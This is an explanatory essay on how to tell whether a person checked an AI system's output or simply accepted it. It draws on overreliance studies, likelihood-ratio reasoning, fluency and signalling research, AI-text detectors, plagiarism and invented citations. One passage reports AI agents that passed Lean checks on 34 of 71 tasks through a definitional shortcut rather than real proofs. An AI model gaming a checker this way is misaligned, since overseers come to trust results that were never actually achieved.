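# How to tell whether a person verified an AI output or simply accepted it

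## What is the difference between verifying an AI output and accepting it?

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft reports, briefings, computer code and letters that they then submit under their own names. The drafts contain mistakes often enough that it matters whether the person checked them before passing them on. Someone who verifies a draft might look up the figures, find a wrong one and fix it, while someone who simply accepts it might read it through, like it and send it. A manager, teacher or client who receives only the finished text may not be able to tell which happened.

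Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a briefing on a supplier her firm may buy from. Nine of the draft's ten factual claims are right. The seventh is that the supplier's revenue grew 12% last year, but it grew 2% according to the supplier's annual report. She submits the briefing with all ten claims in it. Did she verify the draft or simply accept it?

### Verification, acceptance and reliance

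Verifying an AI output means checking it against something independent, such as a source, a calculation or one's own knowledge, in a way that could lead one to reject it. An analyst who has followed a supplier for years may verify an output about it in a second, from memory, and leave no trace.

The independence condition excludes some things that look like checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how people respond to chatbot answers, point out that a request for confirmation can send the user back to the same system that made the claim. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, list more familiar methods, such as comparing outside sources, asking an expert and looking up cited references, but they also allow for cross-checking with AI tools. A second AI system can supply a real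 test, though only so far as it does not share the first one's mistakes. The other condition, that the test could have ended in rejection, excludes the analyst who opens the annual report merely to find a page number to cite for her 12%. (Someone who opens it in good faith and fails to notice the 2% is a harder case.)

Uncritical acceptance means using an output without any such test and without a considered reason for skipping it. Justified reliance also means using an output untested, but for a good reason, such as low stakes or a known record of accuracy on that kind of task. If the briefing's third claim gives the year the supplier was founded and nothing depends on it, the analyst may sensibly leave it unchecked. An observer usually can't see everything needed to apply these definitions. Biswas and Lin label any user who proceeds without a visible check or challenge "accepting", so a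 user who quietly consulted a reference book may get the same label as one who consulted nothing.

Overreliance is a different kind of term because it applies only when the AI is wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, define it as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations" and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude and may not lead to action. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the idea to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who contrasted the misuse of automation with its disuse. It also finds broad agreement that overreliance is typically unintentional.

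The analyst overrelied on the seventh claim whether or not she checked it, because a person can check a claim and still miss the error. She did not overrely on the other nine claims, which were correct, even if she never checked them. Counting cases of overreliance is therefore a poor way to count failures to check.

### Reading, understanding, checking and judging fitness

Someone who says "I went through it" may mean that they read the output, understood it, checked it, or judged whether it suited the purpose. Any of these can happen without the others.

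The analyst may read every line of the briefing, even if she could not explain its sentence about loan covenants to a colleague. She may understand the seventh claim, and why 12% growth would matter to a buyer, without ever opening the annual report to check it. Understanding would help her notice an absurd figure, but 12% is plausible. A colleague could catch the error without reading or understanding the prose, by running a script that compares every number in the briefing with a company database.

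In an extreme case from mathematics, the AI company Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard compiled the proof, ran a checking tool on it and reported, "It checks out" (Xena Project, *FLT*, 2026). The proof runs to more than 13.4 million lines, but nobody needs to read them to confirm that it is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a correct but incomprehensible proof settles whether a theorem is true without giving mathematicians the ideas that made the theorem worth proving.

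Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. The glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". Its entry for *validation* concerns the requirements for a specific intended use. Buzzard's project illustrates the difference. He had promised his funders a document through which people could explore the modern proof of Fermat's theorem. Anthropic's proof passed the check but did not fulfil that promise. It follows a 1995 exposition, and he thought the company was unlikely to write such a guide.

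An output can also pass a check without being what somebody wanted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents whose work on 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Lean checks whether the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one somebody wanted proved. A person can also soundly judge an output unfit for its purpose after reading almost none of it, as when the head of purchasing glances at the analyst's briefing and sends it back because it covers the wrong subsidiary.

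Checking also comes in degrees. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of ten mathematical results that OpenAI had announced. One reviewer had recalculated a central constant and found the argument consistent, but declined to claim that he or she had rederived every estimate. The audit uses the category "verification incomplete" for steps that were not checked deeply enough to support a judgement either way. Its rule that failing to find an error does not verify the whole also applies to a briefing. If the analyst read ten claims, looked up two and noticed nothing odd in the rest, she verified only the two she looked up.

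### One output, at one moment

So the question is whether the analyst had verified each claim when she submitted it. Whether she is generally a careful person is a separate question. Lau and colleagues study that general trait, treating critical thinking in AI use as a disposition. Across six studies with 1,341 participants, they built a 13-item questionnaire to measure it. People with higher scores reported checking more often and in more ways, and judged a chatbot's answers more accurately in a fact-checking task.

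Without any evidence from the case itself, a high score would be a fair reason to expect her to check, but it would not show that she looked up the seventh claim on a busy afternoon. Careful people skip some checks, sometimes for good reasons, and a careless person may already know whether a claim is right. If she checks the claim against the annual report the day after submitting it, she has verified it, but it was still unverified when she submitted it.

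### What one approval is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the initial odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

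Take two people. The verifier tests every claim, catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct claim. The accepter approves everything. Suppose the AI system is right 95% of the time. The verifier approves all of the correct claims and lets through a fifth of the wrong ones:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96

An accepter approves a claim with probability 1.00 and a verifier with probability 0.96, so one approval is about 1.04 times as probable if the person is an accepter. An observer who began at even odds would raise the probability of acceptance only from 50% to 51%. Ten approvals are slightly stronger evidence. If errors occur independently, the verifier approves ten claims in a row about 66% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.5 and the observer moves to 60%.

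The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct claim is generous. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reviewer who objected to one of the OpenAI proofs because of a faulty copy. Software extracting text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, the approval rate falls to about 91% and the ratio for one approval rises to 1.10, which is still very weak evidence.

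The analyst's approvals become informative once an observer knows which claim is wrong. A verifier would have approved the incorrect seventh claim with probability 0.20, and an accepter with probability 1.00. Her approval of that claim therefore favours acceptance by a ratio of 5, which moves an observer from even odds to an 83% probability that she accepted the output without verifying it. The remaining 17% is the probability that she tested the claim and missed the problem. Her approval of the nine correct claims has a ratio of exactly 1, because both kinds of person would have approved them all. Some tests plant known mistakes in an output because only the incorrect claims help distinguish the two.

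### Why a correct answer does not settle it

Now suppose the briefing had reached the manager with 2% in it, and the manager never saw the draft. The analyst may have corrected the figure, or the AI system may have got it right the first time. If the verifier repairs every error she catches, 99% of her claims end up correct, against 95% for the accepter. The ratio is again about 1.04, but now it favours verification. Roughly 90% of verifiers would produce a briefing with ten correct claims out of ten, compared with 60% of accepters, a ratio of about 1.5.

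This evidence is weaker when the AI system is more accurate. If the system is right 99% of the time, ten correct claims have a ratio of only about 1.08. Liu and colleagues note that most studies of overreliance look at final results, which researchers cannot use to distinguish active, rational reliance from blind compliance.

Reliance is also hard to judge when the person already agreed with the AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, so the measure is undefined when the two agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise classifies people by whether, after a disagreement, they keep a correct first answer against bad advice, abandon it, or replace a wrong answer with a right one. Experimenters can do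 this because they record the first answer before showing the advice. The analyst's manager has no such record. If the analyst already believed that growth was 2%, and the AI's draft agreed, the figure in her briefing is no evidence that she relied on the AI.

### When leaving an output unchecked is reasonable

Checking takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than catching the errors. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reduces a reader's choice to ignoring a text, trusting it or verifying it. Verifying is at least as good as trusting only if the probability that the text is wrong, multiplied by the damage from a mistake, is at least as large as the effort of checking.

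Suppose the analyst needs five minutes to look up a claim. A wrong founding year might take twenty minutes to apologize for and correct, so the threshold is 75%, and she should accept the year without checking if the system is right 95% of the time. A wrong growth figure might lead to 500 minutes of work on a bad purchase, which raises the threshold to 99%, so she should look it up. A second threshold is the time needed to check divided by the value of a correct text, also measured in minutes. Below that threshold, the text is so unlikely to be right that ignoring it is better than checking it.

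These calculations need an error rate, which someone has to measure. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time that AI saves, concludes that a worker should stop checking only once the error rate is low enough for the stakes. In the paper's words, "Autonomy is earned by checking." An impression that the system is usually fine is not a record of its accuracy. The model also predicts that, while the error rate is above this threshold, a better AI system will not reduce the errors that slip past well-calibrated workers, because they will check less as the system improves and save time instead.

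Whether a person's reliance on an AI output is justified depends on whose stakes are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how hard to check and an employer who cares more than the worker about failure and less about the worker's effort. With the paper's illustrative values and a worker of middling speed, if the AI system is right 65% of the time, the worker's best choice is to check at about two-thirds of full effort, which catches 58% of the errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, the worker's best choice is not to check at all, but the employer would still want enough checking to catch 60% of the errors. The worker's reliance is then reasonable given the worker's own stakes but too great given the employer's.

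Some researchers would not call accepting AI output without checking it appropriate, even when the stakes are shared. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and favour a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who follows a highly accurate system on every decision may do very well, but in their view is only complying. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing in that information separates good advice from bad, the best anyone can do is always follow whichever is more accurate, the person or the AI.

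The second view seems right about the founding year, because asking the analyst to tell good claims from bad one by one means asking for the very check that was not worth making. The first view has more force against a person who never asked how accurate the system was or how much a mistake would matter. That person and the analyst may leave the same claim unchecked, but only the analyst has a reason for doing so.

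## Why does fluent output hide whether anyone understood it?

Before chatbots, the manager who received the supplier briefing could have learned something about the analyst from the writing alone. A clear paragraph on loan covenants took knowledge and perhaps an hour of work, and someone who did not understand the covenants would probably have written a muddled one. Now an AI system writes the clear paragraph for anyone who asks, so the manager can infer much less about the analyst from its fluency, meaning how smooth and finished a text appears regardless of its accuracy. Fluency may also mislead the analyst, who may take the ease of reading the draft as a sign that it is true or that she understands it.

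### What good writing used to cost

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how behaviour can reveal hidden qualities. A signal is believable when sending it takes less effort or money for people who have the quality than for people who lack it, because then mostly the people who have it will send it.

Suppose 70% of analysts who understand a supplier's finances would write a clear briefing unaided, compared with 20% of those who do not. Analysts who understand are then 3.5 times as likely to write a clear briefing, so an observer who starts at even odds and reads one should put the chance that its writer understands at 78%. If AI raises the two figures to 98% and 95%, the ratio drops to about 1.03 and the chance to 51%.

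Those numbers are invented, but Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short jobs with written proposals. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to evidence that the worker had read the job post and understood the goal and difficulty of the task. As a rough measure of effort, they used the time between opening the post and applying, taken from the site's click records.

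Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. The benefit seems to have shrunk because the score had stopped reflecting effort. Before ChatGPT, the same worker's proposals scored higher when the worker spent longer on them. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored lower when workers spent longer on them, perhaps because the raw draft already scored so well. These proposals averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

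Among workers who got the job, a higher score no longer predicted that they would complete it with a five-star rating, as it once had. Time spent on the proposal still did. The work behind a proposal mattered as much as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

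Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring to the job but showed no detectable willingness to pay for clean English, a professional tone or other generic qualities. So the evidence that polish has lost value as a signal is weaker than the evidence that apparent understanding has, and apparent understanding is closer to what the analyst's manager wants to know.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same site's AI tool with a simpler measure, the overlap in wording between a worker's letter and the job post. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews. Workers sent more than 75% of the AI-written letters within a minute of generating them and about 5% after five minutes or more, but employers couldn't see those times.

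Job applicants write to persuade, while a briefing is meant to inform. Galdin and Silbert expect AI to be more helpful when people write to inform, because they can provide fuller information when writing takes less effort. The AI-drafted briefing may well be better than the one the analyst would have written alone, but readers can learn less about her from it.

### Why an available answer feels like knowledge

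Psychologists call the ease of taking in information processing fluency, and people often treat that ease as a sign of truth. The habit is useful as long as accurate texts tend to be easier to read. Outside help can also make people overestimate their own knowledge. In experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in 2015, searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things.

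Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when an AI answer is available and wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always reply "I don't know", and some could also consult an AI system. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong, so that nobody could explain the results as sensible reliance on a good adviser. (At least one of the 18 stored AI answers, a green turtle in the animated film *Momo*, did count as acceptable under the scoring key.)

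The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported together that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100. These results come from different experiments. The "I don't know" figures are from experiment 1b, while the accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups of experiments 2, 3 and 4. Only experiment 2 measured confidence. The rise from 30 to 76, a factor of about 2.5, is for people who were not paid for accuracy. Among those who were, confidence nearly doubled, from 38 to 74.

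| Experiment | People | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Same, paid for accuracy | Correct, without AI → with AI | Same, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | – | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | – | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: as 1b, payment rule repeated at each question | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% | 28% → 11% | 27% → 16% |
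| 4: as 3, AI answer always shown | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% | 27% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer they had or could have reached. In the unpaid groups of experiment 2, people without AI were correct 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30, while people with AI were correct 10% of the time and rated it at 76. In earlier work on "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave found that when people consulted an AI that was wrong, their confidence rose as their accuracy fell.

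The paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Payment led people to consult the AI less often (in experiment 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and made those with AI more accurate. It also led people with AI to answer "I don't know" more often in experiments 3 and 4, though not detectably in experiment 2, where the payment rule appeared only once, at the start.

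Even so, people with AI answered far more often than was in their interest. In experiment 3, the paid group with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question under the payment rule, while the paid group without AI lost about half a cent.

These experiments varied whether people had an AI answer, but not how fluent it was. Marcoccia and colleagues think fluency lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to answer. They also allow that people may simply trust AI, or that having any answer available makes it easier to commit. The results show that people became less willing to withhold judgement. They do not show whether people checked less, because the experiments did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere.

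### Does the wording itself make a difference?

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information in a more or less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style, which they say keeps people from thinking of the assistant as a machine that lacks human judgement.

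The experiment also gave some participants a warning icon, an optional verification button, or a verification button they had to press before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. That would not explain the fall in trust among people who had to press it.

A conversational style is only one part of fluency, and a stiff answer can also be well written. But the result still matters for the analyst. If she asks a chatbot about supplier growth and it answers her exact question in a warm, direct style, that style may make the 12% more believable to her without adding any support for it.

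### When readers have only the text

The manager has a harder task than the analyst because he sees only the finished briefing. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate and others contained inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, but the researchers had matched them for length, tone and scholarly style. With no label or other aid, readers rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

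The difference was not statistically significant (p = .43), but this does not prove that readers found true and false text equally believable. The p-value means that if there were no real difference, about 43% of such experiments would still show a gap at least this large. A rough 95% interval, worked back from the p-value, runs from true text scoring 1.7 points lower than false text to 0.7 points higher. Showing that the ratings were practically equal would require choosing the smallest difference that matters, say half a point, and finding that the whole interval lay within half a point of zero.

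The study's design may also have hidden some ability to spot falsehoods. In the condition without labels, different groups of people rated the true text, which was always about quantum computing, and the false texts, which were about silk and matcha. Quantum computing sounds less believable than tea, and this may have offset any tendency to find the true text more credible. The study also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, who would have had the best chance of recognizing made-up claims from memory.

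The same participants did much better when a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had support. With the panel, true summaries averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93. The researchers had set the panel to be right every time, so this is close to the best such a tool could do. When they tested an automatic version of the underlying score on 200 AI answers, it separated false answers from true ones only slightly better than chance. The experiment suggests that lay readers need something besides the prose, but it is too small and uneven to show that the prose is no help to them.

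### Does a polished text mean that nobody checked?

If a pleasing answer is easier to believe, people would probably check it less. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to testing this than the other experiments. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them, and used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. One version of the chatbot gave neutral answers, and the other gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and a friendly opening and closing.

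When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened outside websites, but the estimate is so imprecise that warmth could have cut the odds of opening one to a tenth or tripled them.

People were more likely to check an answer by opening non-AI pages if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for the chatbot. It is therefore reasonable to expect that fluency could reduce checking by reducing doubt, but none of these experiments observed that whole sequence.

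People can read fluent answers and still look further. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 of the 199 participants opened non-AI pages for all six questions, while 63 opened none. People in an ordinary office would probably look less often, since the experiment's page offered a search button and the participants knew that an extension was tracking them. Opening a page also does not prove that someone tested the answer. But an observer could not have told from the chatbot's prose which participants had looked further.

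In the briefing, too, the sentence about revenue growth reads just as smoothly after the analyst finds the 2% in the annual report and corrects the draft's 12%. Analysts who verify the draft and analysts who simply accept it will both submit polished text nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and polish should hardly change the manager's estimate of whether the analyst checked.

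Treating fluent writing as a sign of carelessness also penalizes careful writers. Cui and colleagues found that after the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply weakened by 36%, even for letters written without the tool. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who wrote every word themselves also got less credit for their work.

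## How does this differ from plagiarism?

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, so it depends on where the material came from and whether the writer gave credit. Verification depends on whether anyone tested the content before relying on it. A text can pass one test and fail the other. If the AI system put its 12% into a sentence that matches nothing in print, the analyst who submits it has copied from nobody but is still wrong about the supplier. If she copies a paragraph from a trade magazine without credit after confirming every figure in it, she has plagiarised an accurate paragraph.

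A writer can also credit a source without testing its claims. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and leads to the right page. But the report's main causal argument only repeats an earlier scholar's, and its writer never went back to the evidence against that argument.

### Four ways to produce a briefing

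| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-written** | The analyst keeps the AI system's draft but checks it line by line, finds 2% in the annual report and corrects the 12%. | She submits the draft as it came, with the 12% in it. |
| **Human-written** | She writes the briefing herself and checks each figure against the annual report. | She asks a chatbot about the supplier and writes, in her own words, that revenue rose by about an eighth. |

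A manager who needs accurate figures cares about the columns, while a ban on AI writing sorts people by row.

Schnell's (2026) essay on AI-text detection, *Who Wrote This?*, is a real example close to the top left cell. Schnell reports that an OpenAI model proposed structures, suggested literature and wrote portions of the early drafts. He then checked the cited literature, corrected mathematical errors, removed claims he thought inaccurate and rewrote most sections. Because he rewrote so much, it is hard to say which row the essay belongs in. "AI-generated" could mean that some machine-written words remain, that most do, that the first draft came from a model, or that the main argument did. Schnell points out that a text can meet one of these definitions but not another.

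The bottom right cell also has a real example. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed sentences to programmer Scott Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One of the reporters explained that he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of direct quotes (404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). He added that the text was "human-written by us". That may well be true of everything outside the quotation marks, but it is a claim about authorship and doesn't show whether anyone checked the quotes. Searching the blog for the quoted sentences would have exposed the mistake.

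### What detectors and similarity scores measure

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether AI produced it. How often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated depends heavily on which detector is used and what counts as a positive result.

In the best recent results, AI detectors rarely flagged human writing by mistake. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from applicants to an American master's programme. Almost nobody could have used ChatGPT for the essays from 2020 to 2022, so nearly every flag on them was an error. The detectors flagged between 0.0% and 0.3% of these essays on their strictest labels, and up to 2.8% when essays labelled "mixed" were included. Each applicant submitted five essays, so the share of applicants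 with at least one flagged essay was higher. In 2022, it was 11.9% for Pangram on the looser standard.

Other detectors do far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available ones on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ran from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Professional editors then polished the same manuscripts, which raised one detector's error rate from 20% to 27% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

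A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the essays it flags. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of them along with 495 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, like the worst strict-label figure in Isley and colleagues' data, the 16% rises to about 76%. When some texts could have come from either a person or an AI, even better software can't avoid all errors. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible average error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions, so a 10% overlap means an error rate of at least 5%.

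A correct flag from an AI detector may also reveal little about what the AI system did. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any of the originals. The researchers then had a Google model reword each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the article. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts and 97% of the new ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 84%. A flagged abstract could therefore come from an author who had AI polish her own summary or from one who had AI write it, though the rewording instructions allowed more than grammar fixes.

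The more basic problem for the manager is that detecting an AI draft doesn't establish whether the analyst checked it. Suppose that 60% of analysts who check their briefings start from an AI draft, compared with 80% of those who don't, and that a detector flags 97% of AI drafts and 1% of everything else. A flag is then about 1.3 times as likely if the analyst did not check, which raises an observer's probability that the analyst did not check from 50% to 57%. That increase comes entirely from the assumed link between using AI and skipping checks. If both groups used AI equally often, a flag would be equally likely in both, however accurate the detector.

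Similarity scores are even weaker evidence of whether a person verified an AI output. Turnitin, whose software compares student papers with web pages, journals and earlier papers, tells teachers that it does not check for plagiarism. The score is the percentage of a text that matches other sources, and the teacher decides whether the matches are proper quotation or copying. The score of the analyst's briefing would rise if it quoted the supplier's annual report accurately, but not if the quotation were invented.

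### Disclosure and responsibility

Publishers also ask authors to disclose their use of AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which issues recommendations for medical journals, expanded its guidance on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people who use an AI tool should disclose which one they used and for what purpose, but they need not list what they checked.

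Some authors volunteer more. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) declare that they used three chatbots for language editing and help with code, and that they "reviewed all AI-assisted content". They mention checking but don't explain what the review involved. Someone who tested every line and someone who skimmed the text could both sign that statement in good faith, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Schnell's account is more useful because he names what he checked, although readers still have only his word for it.

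A signed statement may not even establish who wrote the text. Isley and colleagues studied a master's programme whose applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero still gave its strictest label to at least one essay from 56% of applicants, far more than its false positives could explain.

Zhang and colleagues object that a "Made with AI" label identifies an author to readers without showing what supports any particular claim. They cite experiments in which such labels made people rate news headlines as less accurate even when the headlines were true.

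In research publishing, authors are responsible for a paper's text even if they didn't write it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds authors "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including the parts an AI tool produced (COPE (2023)). ICMJE's *A. Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, and tells authors to review and edit AI-generated content carefully. If a paper gives the wrong dose of a drug, its authors are responsible for the error even if a model generated the number.

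Being responsible for mistakes gives authors a reason to check, and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, adds a penalty for unchecked AI output. But authors are equally responsible whether or not they checked, so a reader can't infer from that responsibility alone that they did.

### Can someone plagiarise without knowing it?

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) gives a reason to doubt that plagiarism and unverified acceptance of AI output are separate concerns. Language models learn from large collections of other people's work and generally cannot trace a passage back to its sources. A researcher can therefore publish a model's fluent answer without knowing that somebody else had already worked it out. Mossel calls this "automated plagiarism" because the missing credit results from how the text was generated rather than from the researcher's intent.

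On this view, the analyst must do more than check her facts. Her briefing might predict that the supplier's margins will shrink when a copper contract expires. She could confirm the contract and its expiry date and still be passing off a trade journalist's analysis as her own.

How often this happens is less clear. Mossel's evidence is mostly about models reproducing text word for word, though Mossel expects the same to hold for ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested for copied ideas. They gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24%) had copied or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the researchers behind that work confirmed it. Six more cases, which Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm, would bring the figure to 36%. One proposal followed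 a published method step by step but renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study had scored that proposal for novelty without noticing the copying.

Most of these documents came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rate may differ now. People told to assume plagiarism may also overestimate it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' scores substantially. The experts placed the other 32 documents below the study's threshold for plagiarism. The findings support Mossel's worry that unknowing plagiarism is common enough to matter, but they don't show that most AI output is copied.

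Mossel's first remedy is for researchers to check carefully whether a result already exists before claiming it. This is verification, because a literature search could disprove the output's claim that the idea is new. Asking the model is not a substitute, but Mossel describes users who ask, get a reply that it could find nothing, and then declare the result new.

This kind of checking is harder than looking up a growth rate because the checker doesn't know in advance which document to open. When Gupta and Pruthi gave language models a deliberately plagiarised proposal and its source, the models detected the copying about 89% of the time. The rate fell to between 51% and 69% when the models had to search for the source first. Turnitin did not find the source in any of the 12 confirmed cases.

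Search tools have since improved. Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran a contest with 200 papers that language models had assembled from two to four real ones. On average, the winning system placed 85% of a paper's sources among its top ten candidates from a collection of 100,000. But the organisers had chosen papers that kept traces of their sources, and every source was in the collection. Outside a contest, a search that finds nothing may have missed the source, and a researcher who finds candidates must still read them.

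### When one test has to do both jobs

Suppose a firm receives 100 briefings, 60 drafted by AI systems and 40 by people, and the authors checked half of each group. The firm wants reliable briefings, so it buys a detector that identifies AI writing without error, and it rejects every briefing the detector flags. It rejects 30 checked briefings and accepts 20 unchecked ones, so it makes the wrong decision on 50 of the 100, as many as it would expect from tossing a coin.

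Real detectors can also be unfair. Karr and colleagues found that software for disguising AI text got nearly all of it past both detectors, so a writer who openly has her own prose polished may be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a fully generated draft. They did not measure whether flagged writers were punished. A detector also would not flag the analyst who restates a chatbot's 12% figure in her own words. Greiner-Petter and colleagues, who work on plagiarism detection, also reject AI classifiers as a sufficient test, because AI-generated text does not by itself imply misconduct.

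Sometimes authorship is the right thing to ask about. The master's programme required applicants to complete their applications personally, so an applicant who submits an essay written by a chatbot breaks that rule even if every word is true. Schnell notes that each step from "this resembles AI text" to "this student used AI" to "this student broke the rules" requires further evidence, and suggests that an instructor might question the student.

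A firm can also make the opposite mistake. If it tests briefings only for accuracy, it will accept the paragraph from the trade magazine, because every figure in it is right.

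## What can the finished work show?

A mistake that checking would have removed can be good evidence that the analyst did not check her briefing. For example, the briefing may cite a market study that does not exist, or include a sentence in which the chatbot offers to shorten the text for her. Polished prose gives the manager almost no evidence of whether she checked it.

### References to works that do not exist

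A language model can cite an article that doesn't exist, giving it believable authors, a believable title and a real journal. Searching for the title usually reveals the problem within a minute, so if the reference is still in the finished text, probably nobody searched for it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the year's broadest count of invented references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two scholarly databases and, if neither had it, in Google Scholar. Some real titles never match because software misreads them or the source is obscure, but the share of unmatched titles was stable until late 2022. They attributed the rise since then to language models. By August 2025, this increase amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv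 and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. Assuming the trend held to December, they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

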